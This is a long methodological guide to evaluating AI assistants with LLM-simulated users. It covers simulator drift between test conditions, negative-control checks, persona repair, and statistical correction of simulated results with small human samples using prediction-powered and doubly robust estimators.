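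Public datasets can share participants without anyone noticing. *PRISM-X* brought back participants from PRISM, so a simulator trained on PRISM may have learned from the same people it is later used to simulate. That is acceptable if the aim is to predict those individuals from their earlier data, but it makes a poor test of whether the simulator works for people it wasn't trained on.

Zhou and colleagues kept their 451 participants' conversations out of training for this reason. *CUEing User Simulators* includes a test in which the system reads a finished human conversation and then replays the task as that person. The replay can show whether the simulator reproduces known failures, but the sampled users are a better guide to a new study, which has no human conversations yet.

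### Retraining as habits change

For training, Suh and colleagues used WildChat conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People adapt to their assistants, so someone used to a newer one may type shorter requests or expect it to remember more.

To see how much this mattered, they trained another simulator on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. Both simulators ranked the same five assistants in the same order, but the best assistant's lead over the second was 2.2 points with the first simulator and 6.0 with the other. An old simulator may therefore be good enough for choosing between assistants but still give an inaccurate estimate of the difference between them.

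Rather than retrain on a schedule, a team can check every few months whether the simulator is out of date by measuring its perplexity on new conversations and repeating a small comparison with people. If perplexity has clearly risen, or the assistants' success rates now differ between simulated users and people, the simulator needs new data. The same checks are needed after a major change to the assistant, because the old logs don't include people's reactions to its new kind of reply.

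### When to use a prompted general model

A prompted general model is usually the better choice if the task has detailed instructions and the team has no logs of people doing it. GPT-4o did better than UserLM-8B on τ-bench, and GPT-5.4 Mini without a persona came within 9 points of the human success rate. A prompted model is also more practical for a new service, a language with few logs or a study that has to follow 500 written personas.

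General models' judgements of conversations also match people's more closely than trained simulators' do. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's survey answers scored 73.7 for agreement with people's answers, compared with 67.4 for UserLM-8B and 61.6 for HumanLM-opinion. A team can therefore have a trained simulator hold the conversations and a general model judge them, though it should check the combination as a whole against people.

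Training is easiest to justify when the team has plenty of suitable logs, will reuse the simulator in many studies and cares about how assistants handle vague or impatient users. Even then, the team should also test the prompted model in the same pilot with real people. If its error in the outcome is no larger than the trained simulator's, the team can avoid collecting, protecting and updating the logs.

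## Keeping the simulated people the same across test conditions

A simulator, whether prompted or trained, can play one kind of person with assistant A and another with assistant B, even when both conversations start from the same persona. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*.

In a human experiment, random assignment spreads different kinds of people evenly between the groups, and a participant's race or athletic past doesn't depend on which assistant they get. A simulated person starts with only the traits in the persona. The language model fills in the rest as it writes, based on the conversation so far, including the assistant's messages.

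Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One discusses his exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity more generally. To keep the conversation coherent, the simulator may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the general one. If the general coach gets higher satisfaction scores, it may be more helpful, or its simulated users may be easier to please.

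### The comparison that has to hold

For a given persona, the comparison between the coaches is fair if

$$P(X \mid A=1, L) = P(X \mid A=0, L)$$

$A$ is the test condition, which is 0 for the technical coach and 1 for the general one. $L$ is the set of traits stated in the persona, such as being 30 and male. $X$ is the whole person, including traits the persona leaves out, such as fitness. $P(X \mid A, L)$ is how common each kind of person is among simulated users with that persona and that coach. The equation means that changing the coach must not change the mix of people among users with the same persona.

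Suppose that 50% of athletes and 70% of less active men are satisfied, whichever coach they have, so neither coach is better. The simulator plays an athlete in 60% of conversations with the technical coach but in only 20% with the general one. The satisfaction rates are then

$$\text{technical coach: } 0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 58\%$$

$$\text{general coach: } 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 66\%$$

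The general coach seems 8 points better because of drift alone. Drift can also hide a real difference, if it pushes the other way.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Athletes have more technical conversations about exercise than other people, so a language model learns to infer from a technical conversation that the person is an athlete. That is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but not in an experiment where the team decides who gets which coach.

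Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same pattern in simulated shoppers. They varied the price of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the usual price and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details about the shopper and the shop. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher figures for the shopper's last purchase price and the prices of competing products. As the price rose, willingness to buy fell among 991 Americans in a matching survey, but first rose and then fell among the simulated shoppers.

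A simulated user may still react to the assistant, as people do. *PRISM-X* found that a more sycophantic reply tended to prompt a slightly more sycophantic message from the user, and that the effect was the same size in people and simulated users. Drift, by contrast, is a change in the simulated person's background, which no reply could alter in a real user.

### Asking about traits the assistant cannot change

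Nobody can observe the whole of $X$, so Lin and colleagues look for drift with negative control questions. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about something the test condition can't affect, such as race or citizenship, and compare the answers between conditions. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

The answer to a good control question also has to be related to the traits that might drift. Eye colour is as fixed as race, but it would reveal little about whether the simulator is playing an athlete. For the health coaches, a better question would be whether the man played competitive sport at school.

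Questions about identity need more care. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats a person's sense of belonging to a social group as changing with the situation, and criticises simulations for fixing it in advance. A real nurse might describe herself mainly as a nurse after one conversation and as a grandmother after another, while her citizenship would stay the same.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of answers by total variation distance (TVD):

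$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_z - q_z|$$

where $p_z$ and $q_z$ are the shares of simulated users with the same persona who give answer $z$ after talking to one coach and to the other. Suppose 60% of simulated users say they played competitive sport after talking to one coach, and 45% say so after talking to the other. The shares for "no" are 40% and 55%, so the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. At least 15% of the answers would have to change to make the two sets match. A distance of 0 means identical answers, and 1 means no overlap.

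Small samples inflate this figure. Two fair coins tossed 30 times each rarely give the same number of heads, and, as with ECE, these chance gaps never cancel out. The table shows the average distance when there is no drift and every answer is equally likely.

| Answers per condition | Two possible answers | Five possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

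*Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that the worst-case error of this simple estimate grows with $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $S$ is the number of possible answers and $n$ is the number collected, provided $n$ is not small compared with $S$. Averaging over many personas doesn't help if the team calculates a distance for each persona first, because each distance is inflated.

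The team can estimate the inflation in the measured distance without new conversations by shuffling the condition labels among each persona's answers, recalculating the distance, and repeating this a few hundred times. Only the amount by which the measured distance exceeds the average shuffled distance is evidence of drift.

### The repair loop

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues put more of the person into the persona, so that less is left for the simulator to infer. Their procedure repeats these steps:

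1. Run both conditions several times with each persona, recording the outcome and the answers to the control questions.
2. Calculate the distance for each persona and take the average. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold or the budget has run out.
3. Ask the simulated users about a few more traits that could affect the outcome, such as how often they exercise.
4. For each persona, pick one of the resulting sets of answers at random from all the runs in both conditions, and add it to the persona.
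5. Start new conversations in both conditions with the longer persona.

Step 4 draws answers equally from the two conditions because using only one coach's conversations would build that coach's drift into every persona. If simulated users tell the technical coach they train five times a week and tell the general coach they train once, some personas are assigned the first answer and others the second, and each persona gives the same answer to both coaches.

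The persona has to leave out the answers to the control questions. If it states the simulated person's race, asking about race tests only whether the simulator can retrieve it from the persona.

Lin and colleagues add traits in small batches because long prompts cost more and can make a model perform worse, and because each fixed trait may narrow the range of people in the study. With 100 personas and 30 trials in each condition, a single round takes 6,000 simulated interactions.

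### Three tests of the loop

Lin and colleagues ran the loop in an opinion survey and in conversations about books and films. Five open models, with 4 to 31 billion parameters, each played 100 personas with 30 trials per persona. Gemini 3 Flash played only 10 personas with 5 trials each. Each persona began with only an age and a sex.

In the survey, simulated people read a statement that argued for or against making border security a priority, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two tests, they asked an assistant for a recommendation. The assistant had instructions to talk positively or negatively about a particular book or film, and after several turns the simulated users said how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions covered citizenship, race, party and political ideology. In the survey they also covered five other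 policy priorities, and in the recommendation tests they covered whether the user had already heard of the book or film.

Before any repair, the control answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. The loop then had mixed results:

- **Survey:** the distance fell over the rounds for most models, though for some it rose first.
- **Books:** it clearly fell for Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 3 Flash.
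- **Films:** it clearly fell for Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3 30B. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B had shown very little drift to begin with.

GPT-OSS 20B was the main model for which the loop had little effect in the conversations. It also refused many control questions in some tests, and a simulator that refuses in both conditions can appear not to drift.

The early rise in the survey came when the loop added region, income, education and marital status. Adding religion and religious attendance then tended to lower the distance, and questions written for the specific test, such as whether the person's industry employs many immigrants, lowered it further until it levelled off. Lin and colleagues compare the rise to the known statistical problem that adjusting for some background variables but not others can increase bias. For example, if two unstated traits push the answers in opposite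 directions, fixing only one stops it from offsetting the other.

Another possible explanation is that a very short persona can hide drift. A simulator that outputs "Democrat" in almost every run is unlikely to change its answer. Adding that the person is married and lives in the South may make the party less certain, so the statement on immigration can change it.

The measured effect of the condition also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting it. But Lin and colleagues did not compare the settled effects with those in real people, so the experiments don't show whether the repair made the results more accurate. Their conditions were more sharply opposed than two ordinary assistants would be, so drift may well be smaller when comparing ordinary assistants.

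Some of the fall in distance may come from less small-sample inflation rather than less drift, because longer personas can make a simulator's answers more uniform. With 30 answers per condition and no drift, the average distance is 0.10 when answers to a two-option question split evenly, but 0.04 when 95% of the answers are the same. A team should therefore repeat the shuffling check in every round.

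Holding some of the survey answers constant in the persona could suppress a real effect along with the drift. A real person who has just read about border security might give terrorism a higher priority, so a change in that answer isn't necessarily drift. One of the added questions asked whether the US borders are secure, which is close to what the statements were meant to influence. It is safer to fix only traits that were settled before the conversation, such as occupation or past experience.

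### What extra traits can break

Adding detail to a simulated person can make it less accurate. Gui and Toubia expanded their simulated shoppers' personas in twelve stages, from 14 traits to 30, and compared the predicted purchases with those of real people. The error fell at first and then rose. Gui and Toubia suggest the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they stated the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule few real shoppers follow so strictly.

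The extra traits may also not match the population being studied, because the simulator generates them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), simulated American voters moved to the left as their personas gained more model-written detail, until every state voted Democratic. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the overall mix of control answers sometimes changed during the repair. A team with survey data on real people can take the extra traits from that data instead.

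A lack of preference is particularly hard to hold constant in a simulated user. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They ran similar tests on other pairs of traits, using five open models. When the persona stated a definite preference about the unrelated choice, at most 3.6% of 477 scenarios showed a shift of more than 0.15 in total variation distance. When the persona stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% of scenarios showed a shift that large, depending on the model.

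The models often reported the missing preference correctly, yet the attitude to risk still affected their choices. Ren and colleagues changed the persona rather than the assistant, but their result suggests a problem with relying on control questions. A simulator may describe itself the same way in both conditions and still choose as if it were a different person in each.

Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment instead of adding traits. Their revised prompt explained that the price had been drawn at random and that the customer did not know this. It reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. For the health coaches, a team could add that the man's coach was assigned at random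 and that the coach's style is unrelated to the man's fitness. This is easy to try, but the published test covered single purchase decisions, not conversations.

### When the assistant changes what the simulator remembers

An assistant's style can also change how well the simulator follows its instructions. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulated customers 500 long booking tasks with options to try in a fixed order, such as five car models for a taxi. A script determined which bookings succeeded, so nearly all mistakes came from the simulator.

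Qwen3 235B, playing the customer, completed 62.8% of the tasks correctly when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed. It completed 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the repeated details served as a record of what the customer had already tried. Researchers comparing the two assistants could mistake this for a difference in their ability to make bookings, and questions about race or citizenship would not reveal the problem.

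Teja and colleagues had the simulator write down its progress before each message, including what it had tried, how that had turned out and what to do next. The two completion rates rose to 96.0% and 94.2%. With a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, the same instruction lowered the rate from 25.2% to 16.8%, so a team should test it on its own simulator first.

### How drift combines with the other remedies

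Order randomisation does not remove drift, because drift depends on the assistant, not on the order. Replies from the technical coach suggest that the user is an athlete whether the coach's conversation comes first or second, so the 8-point error in the example is the same in either order. Having one simulated user read both transcripts at the end and pick the better coach keeps the judge the same, but one transcript may still contain an athlete's questions and the other those of a man who rarely exercises.

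The effect of seeds and calibration on drift is so far only inferred. Giving both assistants the same opening message should reduce drift, because both conversations then start with the same clues about the person. The subject of that message could matter too. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o could often infer whether people were Republicans or Democrats from posts that weren't about politics, and more easily from posts about religion than about sport or music. A seed about religion might therefore settle the simulated user's politics before either assistant replies. It might also increase drift if one assistant answers sympathetically and the other critically, and the simulator adopts politics to suit each reply.

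Calibrating a simulator's style to real users could make the simulated person either less or more consistent across test conditions. Real users volunteer less about themselves than simulated ones, so a simulator that imitates them leaves more of the person undefined and gives the assistant's messages more influence over who that person becomes. But a calibrated simulator is also less agreeable, so it may be slower to accept the assistant's assumptions about the person.

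More realistic answers may not make a comparison more accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages. Showing the models examples from similar respondents brought the simulated answers closest to people's, but it made the estimated effects of the messages less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Li and Ji did not measure drift, so it may not be the cause. Still, a team that adopts a new seed or style should ask the control questions again before it relies on the comparison.

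## Correcting the results with a small human sample

A team can randomise the order, choose good topics, calibrate its simulator and check for drift, and still report an average rating that is half a point too high. If people judge some of the same cases, the team can estimate this error and correct the simulated average.

### A worked estimate

Suppose simulated users have rated 2,000 conversations with an assistant on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.1. For another 150 cases, the team has both a simulated rating and a human one. The simulator averages 4.0 on these and people average 3.5, so the simulator overrates them by 0.5. The team takes this off the large average:

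$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{2000} + (\bar{y}_{150} - \bar{f}_{150}) = 4.1 + (3.5 - 4.0) = 3.6$$

where $\bar{f}$ is an average of simulated ratings and $\bar{y}$ an average of human ones. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). The result is 3.6 instead of the people's own 3.5 because the simulator rated the 150 cases slightly lower than the 2,000, which suggests that the 150 happened to include slightly worse conversations.

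Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for simulated ratings, 0.9 for human ratings, and 0.7 for the difference between the two on the same case. The standard errors are then

$$\text{corrected: } \sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{2000} + \frac{0.7^2}{150}} = 0.060, \qquad \text{people alone: } \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{150}} = 0.073$$

| Estimate | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated ratings | 4.1 | 0.018 | 4.06 to 4.14 |
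| 150 human ratings | 3.5 | 0.073 | 3.36 to 3.64 |
| Corrected | 3.6 | 0.060 | 3.48 to 3.72 |

The simulated ratings alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. The team would need about 226 human ratings to get a standard error of 0.060 from people alone, so using the 2,000 simulated ratings reduced the number of human ratings needed by about 76.

### When simulated ratings add nothing

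That saving depends on how strongly simulated and human ratings of the same case correlate. The standard deviations in the example imply a correlation of 0.67, which is high. If the correlation were zero, the difference between the two ratings would vary more than the human ratings alone, and the correction would add noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the simulated ratings a weight $\lambda$:

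$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. For an average, the most precise choice is

$$\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of human and simulated ratings, and $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of human and additional simulated ratings. The table shows how many human ratings the combined data are worth if the correlation changes and everything else in the example stays the same.

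| Correlation | Worth with full weight | Best weight | Worth with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.10 | 151 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 0.31 | 164 |
| 0.5 | 156 | 0.52 | 195 |
| 0.67 | 226 | 0.70 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 601 | 0.94 | 608 |

Giving the simulated ratings full weight makes the estimate worse whenever their correlation with the human ratings is below about 0.48. The best weight prevents this, but at a correlation of 0.1 the simulated ratings add the equivalent of only one person. Adding more simulated ratings hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.67, an unlimited number would raise the equivalent sample size only from 256 to 270 people.

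The team has to estimate the weight from its human sample, so the protection is only approximate when that sample is small. Averaging several simulated judgements of each case, or judging each case in both orders, can raise the correlation by reducing noise, as long as the team treats all cases the same way.

### What real studies have gained

Published gains are small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. They point to the simulator's errors and to the limits of predicting people, who often answer the same question differently on different days.

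Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 human responses on questions about diet, the economy and the US Supreme Court. They simulated the other respondents in four ways, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini. Each range below covers four averages, one for each way of simulating respondents.

| Estimate | Average error | Worth of the 100 human responses |
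|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | – |
| Corrected, full weight | 7% to 19% | 57 to 68 |
| Corrected, tuned weight | 3% to 5% | 101 to 107 |

The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question. The correction removed most of the error, but with the weight tuned, nearly all the information came from the 100 people. Stronger simulators may do better, but *PRISM-X* found weak agreement between individuals and their simulated counterparts, which is a reason not to count on that improvement for preferences between assistants.

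Tuning the weight keeps the estimate from being much less precise than one from people alone, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the simulator. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used answers from 74 people to correct simulated answers to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims. The true average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The correction moved the worst prompted simulator's average much closer to this, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved three good ones further from it, from between 2.01 and 2.06 to 2.11 or 2.12. The four corrected averages were nearly the same, probably because the 74 people happened to rate the claims a little higher than the population did. Without human data, though, the team would not have known which simulators were good.

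Choi and colleagues also trained a simulator on the 74 people's answers and then tried to correct its results with the same answers. The estimate moved only from 1.57 to 1.58 and stayed far too low, because a simulator that has memorised the answers makes almost no errors on them, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. A team therefore needs separate groups of people for calibrating the simulator and for correcting its results. If the budget covers only one group, Krsteski and colleagues' results favour spending most of it on the correction.

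### How many people a simulator can replace

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs human answers to the question under study. A team that has none can use Huang and colleagues' measure, which draws on human answers to similar past questions to estimate how many human respondents a simulator is equivalent to.

Their best figure, about 58 people for GPT-4o on opinion questions, limits what a team can claim. A share estimated from 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With a simulator of that quality, a team can suggest that 80% of users prefer A to B, but it can't distinguish 55% from 50%, however many personas it runs. The figure holds only for questions like the past ones.

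*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) covers studies in which a team adds simulated answers to a small human sample. It measures the amount added as the number of simulated answers multiplied by the weight of each. For example, 100 answers with a weight of 0.2 each count as 20. The method searches for the largest amount that still leaves the confidence intervals reliable.

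### Why one correction can fail

The worked example subtracts 0.5 from the overall average. That correction is right for the average but can be badly wrong for a subset of the results, as *Lost in Simulation* shows. In the study, participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 online-shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, where the agent's success rates with simulated users were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, averaging 50%.

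The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans, so a single correction would subtract 4.8 points. The table shows this correction applied to the two levels with the largest errors.

| Tasks | Simulated users | After subtracting 4.8 | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six levels | 50% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Hardest level | 0% | −4.8% | 30.8% |
| Moderate level | 60% | 55.2% | 39.0% |

The correction is exact overall, but it gives an impossible result for the hardest tasks and removes less than a quarter of the error on the moderate ones. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the study sorted them, but this doesn't change the conclusion about the correction. If a new benchmark had equal numbers of hardest and moderate tasks, the agent's success rate would be 30% with simulated users, the correction would lower it to 25.2%, and the true figure would be 34.9%. Among Americans,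 the simulated results had an outcome calibration error (ECE) of 15.1 points, about three times the overall gap.

The correction also differs between groups of people. The last column shows how much a team would have to add to the simulated 50% to match each group.

| Group | Agent's success | ECE (points) | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | −0.8 |
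| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 | −9.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | +2.1 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 | −16.6 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | −3.8 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | −6.5 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | −6.3 |

The difference in success between the two American dialect groups is well supported, though the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The ECEs are noisier still, because with about 40 people in most groups, each doing four tasks, a perfect simulator would have an ECE of roughly 7 points by chance.

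Changing the simulator's prompt did not remove the need to correct each group's results separately. Telling simulated users to be less polite lowered the ECE by 4.9 points for African American Vernacular English speakers but raised it by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving them a local first name and city lowered it by 7.9 points for Indians but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that one prompt suits every group.

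A team with enough human data can estimate a separate correction for each difficulty level or group. Hullman and colleagues also describe a smoother correction that uses a regression to predict the simulator's error from the features of each case, such as topic, difficulty and the person's age. The team then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated rating before averaging. This works only if the human sample includes people and cases of every relevant kind.

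### Choosing the people and the cases

The human sample should cover every difficulty level, topic and population, because the simulator's error can change with each. Three difficulty levels, four topics and three populations make 36 combinations, so a sample of 360 people would have only ten in each. Balancing the three factors separately, with 120 people per difficulty level, 90 per topic and 120 per population, and fitting a regression that adds up their effects is usually enough. If the team suspects that a particular combination matters, such as older users on hard tasks, it should recruit extra people for it.

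A team may want more human judgements on a rare topic than its share of real use would give. If news makes up 8% of conversations but 20% of the human sample, the overall correction should weight each news case by 0.4 (0.08/0.20) and every other case by 1.15 (0.92/0.80). The team can calculate these weights only if it chose the cases by a rule that gave each one a known chance of selection.

Asking people to rate simulated conversations is cheap, but it corrects only the simulator's judging. If the simulated users never raised a difficult subject, or their manner made the assistant more sycophantic, the human raters see the same unnatural conversations. To support a claim about real use, people need to do the same work as the simulator and hold their own conversations with the assistant. The correlation between the human and simulated results will probably be lower then, and the saving smaller.

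The human sample needs to cover every assistant in the comparison. The simulator may overrate assistant A by more than assistant B, so the error measured on A is a poor estimate of the error on B. In a direct comparison, the team can apply the correction to each person's choice or to the difference between their two ratings. If the team adds a new assistant, it needs new human judgements of that assistant.

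To choose a sample size, a team can start with the number of people it would need without a simulator, which is about 384 to estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points. With plenty of simulated judgements and the best weight, that falls to about $384(1-\rho^2)$, which is 350 people at a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3, 288 at 0.5 and 196 at 0.7. A pilot with 50 people estimates the correlation only roughly. An observed value of 0.3 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.53, so it is safer to plan for a correlation near the bottom of the interval.

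Hullman and colleagues object that a team with enough people to estimate the simulator's error reliably may no longer need the simulator. At a correlation of 0.3, the simulator reduces the number of people needed from 384 to 350, which may not justify the work of building it. The method is most attractive when the simulated data already exist or when each human judgement is very expensive.

### When the people are not a fair sample

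PPI assumes that the human cases are a random sample of the cases the team cares about. But paid participants may be younger than an assistant's real users, and some drop out. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) notes that 104 of the 1,500 people in PRISM gave no ratings after the opening survey. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, 19 of 123 raters were excluded for failing attention checks.

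They combine two ways of dealing with this. One is to train a model that predicts a human rating from the person's characteristics, the conversation and the simulated persona's rating. The other is to give more weight to people of a kind that is too rare in the sample. Their estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat{\alpha}_j\,(Y_j - \hat{\mu}_j)$$

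The first term averages the predicted ratings $\hat{\mu}$ over the $N_t$ cases in the target population. The second term corrects this average using the model's errors on the $N_s$ cases in the human sample, where $Y_j$ is the human rating. The weight $\hat{\alpha}_j$ is larger for people who are under-represented or likely to drop out, and is zero when the rating is missing.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are over 55, but only 20% of the people in the human sample are. Younger people give an average rating of 4.0 and older people 3.0, so the true average is 3.5, while the sample's average is 3.8. Weighting each younger person's rating by 0.625 and each older person's by 2.5 corrects the average to 3.5.

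| Predicted ratings | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 4.0 and 3.0 | None | 3.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
| Wrong: 4.0 for everyone | Correct | 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Wrong: 4.0 for everyone | None | 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8 |

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. It can still be right when the persona ratings are poor, because the model uses them as only one of several inputs.

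Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on conversations from PRISM, using GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones, and on DICES, using real human ratings. They deliberately made the samples unrepresentative and removed some ratings. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the true average.

| Method | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 0% | 1% |
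| RePPI, a later version of PPI | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 93% | 86% |

Despite its 0% coverage, ordinary PPI had an average error of only 1.0 point on PRISM's 100-point scale, compared with 10.0 for the persona ratings alone and 0.5 for the doubly robust method. Ordinary PPI's intervals missed the true value because they were too narrow for even that small error. The doubly robust intervals were about two-thirds wider, but on DICES they still missed more often than they should.

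The method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. It assumes that paid participants and real users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same conversation alike. If paid participants are more patient than real users of the same age and background, the estimate will be too favourable. Weighting also can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample.

### Which claims need people

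*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends using simulated participants to screen hypotheses quickly and human data to estimate effect sizes. Screening works best for large effects. In one set of simulated social experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. In a large set of replications that they also review, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for studies on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

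In the guide below, a human subsample corrects the simulated results, while a full human study is large enough to support the claim without a simulator.

| Claim or decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This version has a fault worth investigating | Simulation alone |
| These two of our twenty versions are worth testing with people | Simulation alone, if it has ranked similar assistants correctly before |
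| 60% of users prefer A, or the average rating is 3.6 | Human subsample |
| The agent completes 45% of tasks for real customers | Human subsample covering every difficulty level |
| A is slightly better than B | Human subsample, or a full study if the correlation is low |
| A works equally well for older and younger users | Human subsample with enough people in each group to report separately |
| Personalisation gives each person the assistant they prefer | Full human study |
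| Using A for a month changes people's wellbeing or opinions | Full human study |
| A is safe for people in crisis | Full human study, with expert review and safeguards for participants |

A team that later tests its shortlist on people should publish the simulated ranking next to the human one, including the cases where they differ. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories do this routinely, because it would show how large a simulated difference has to be in a given field before it is likely to appear in human results too.
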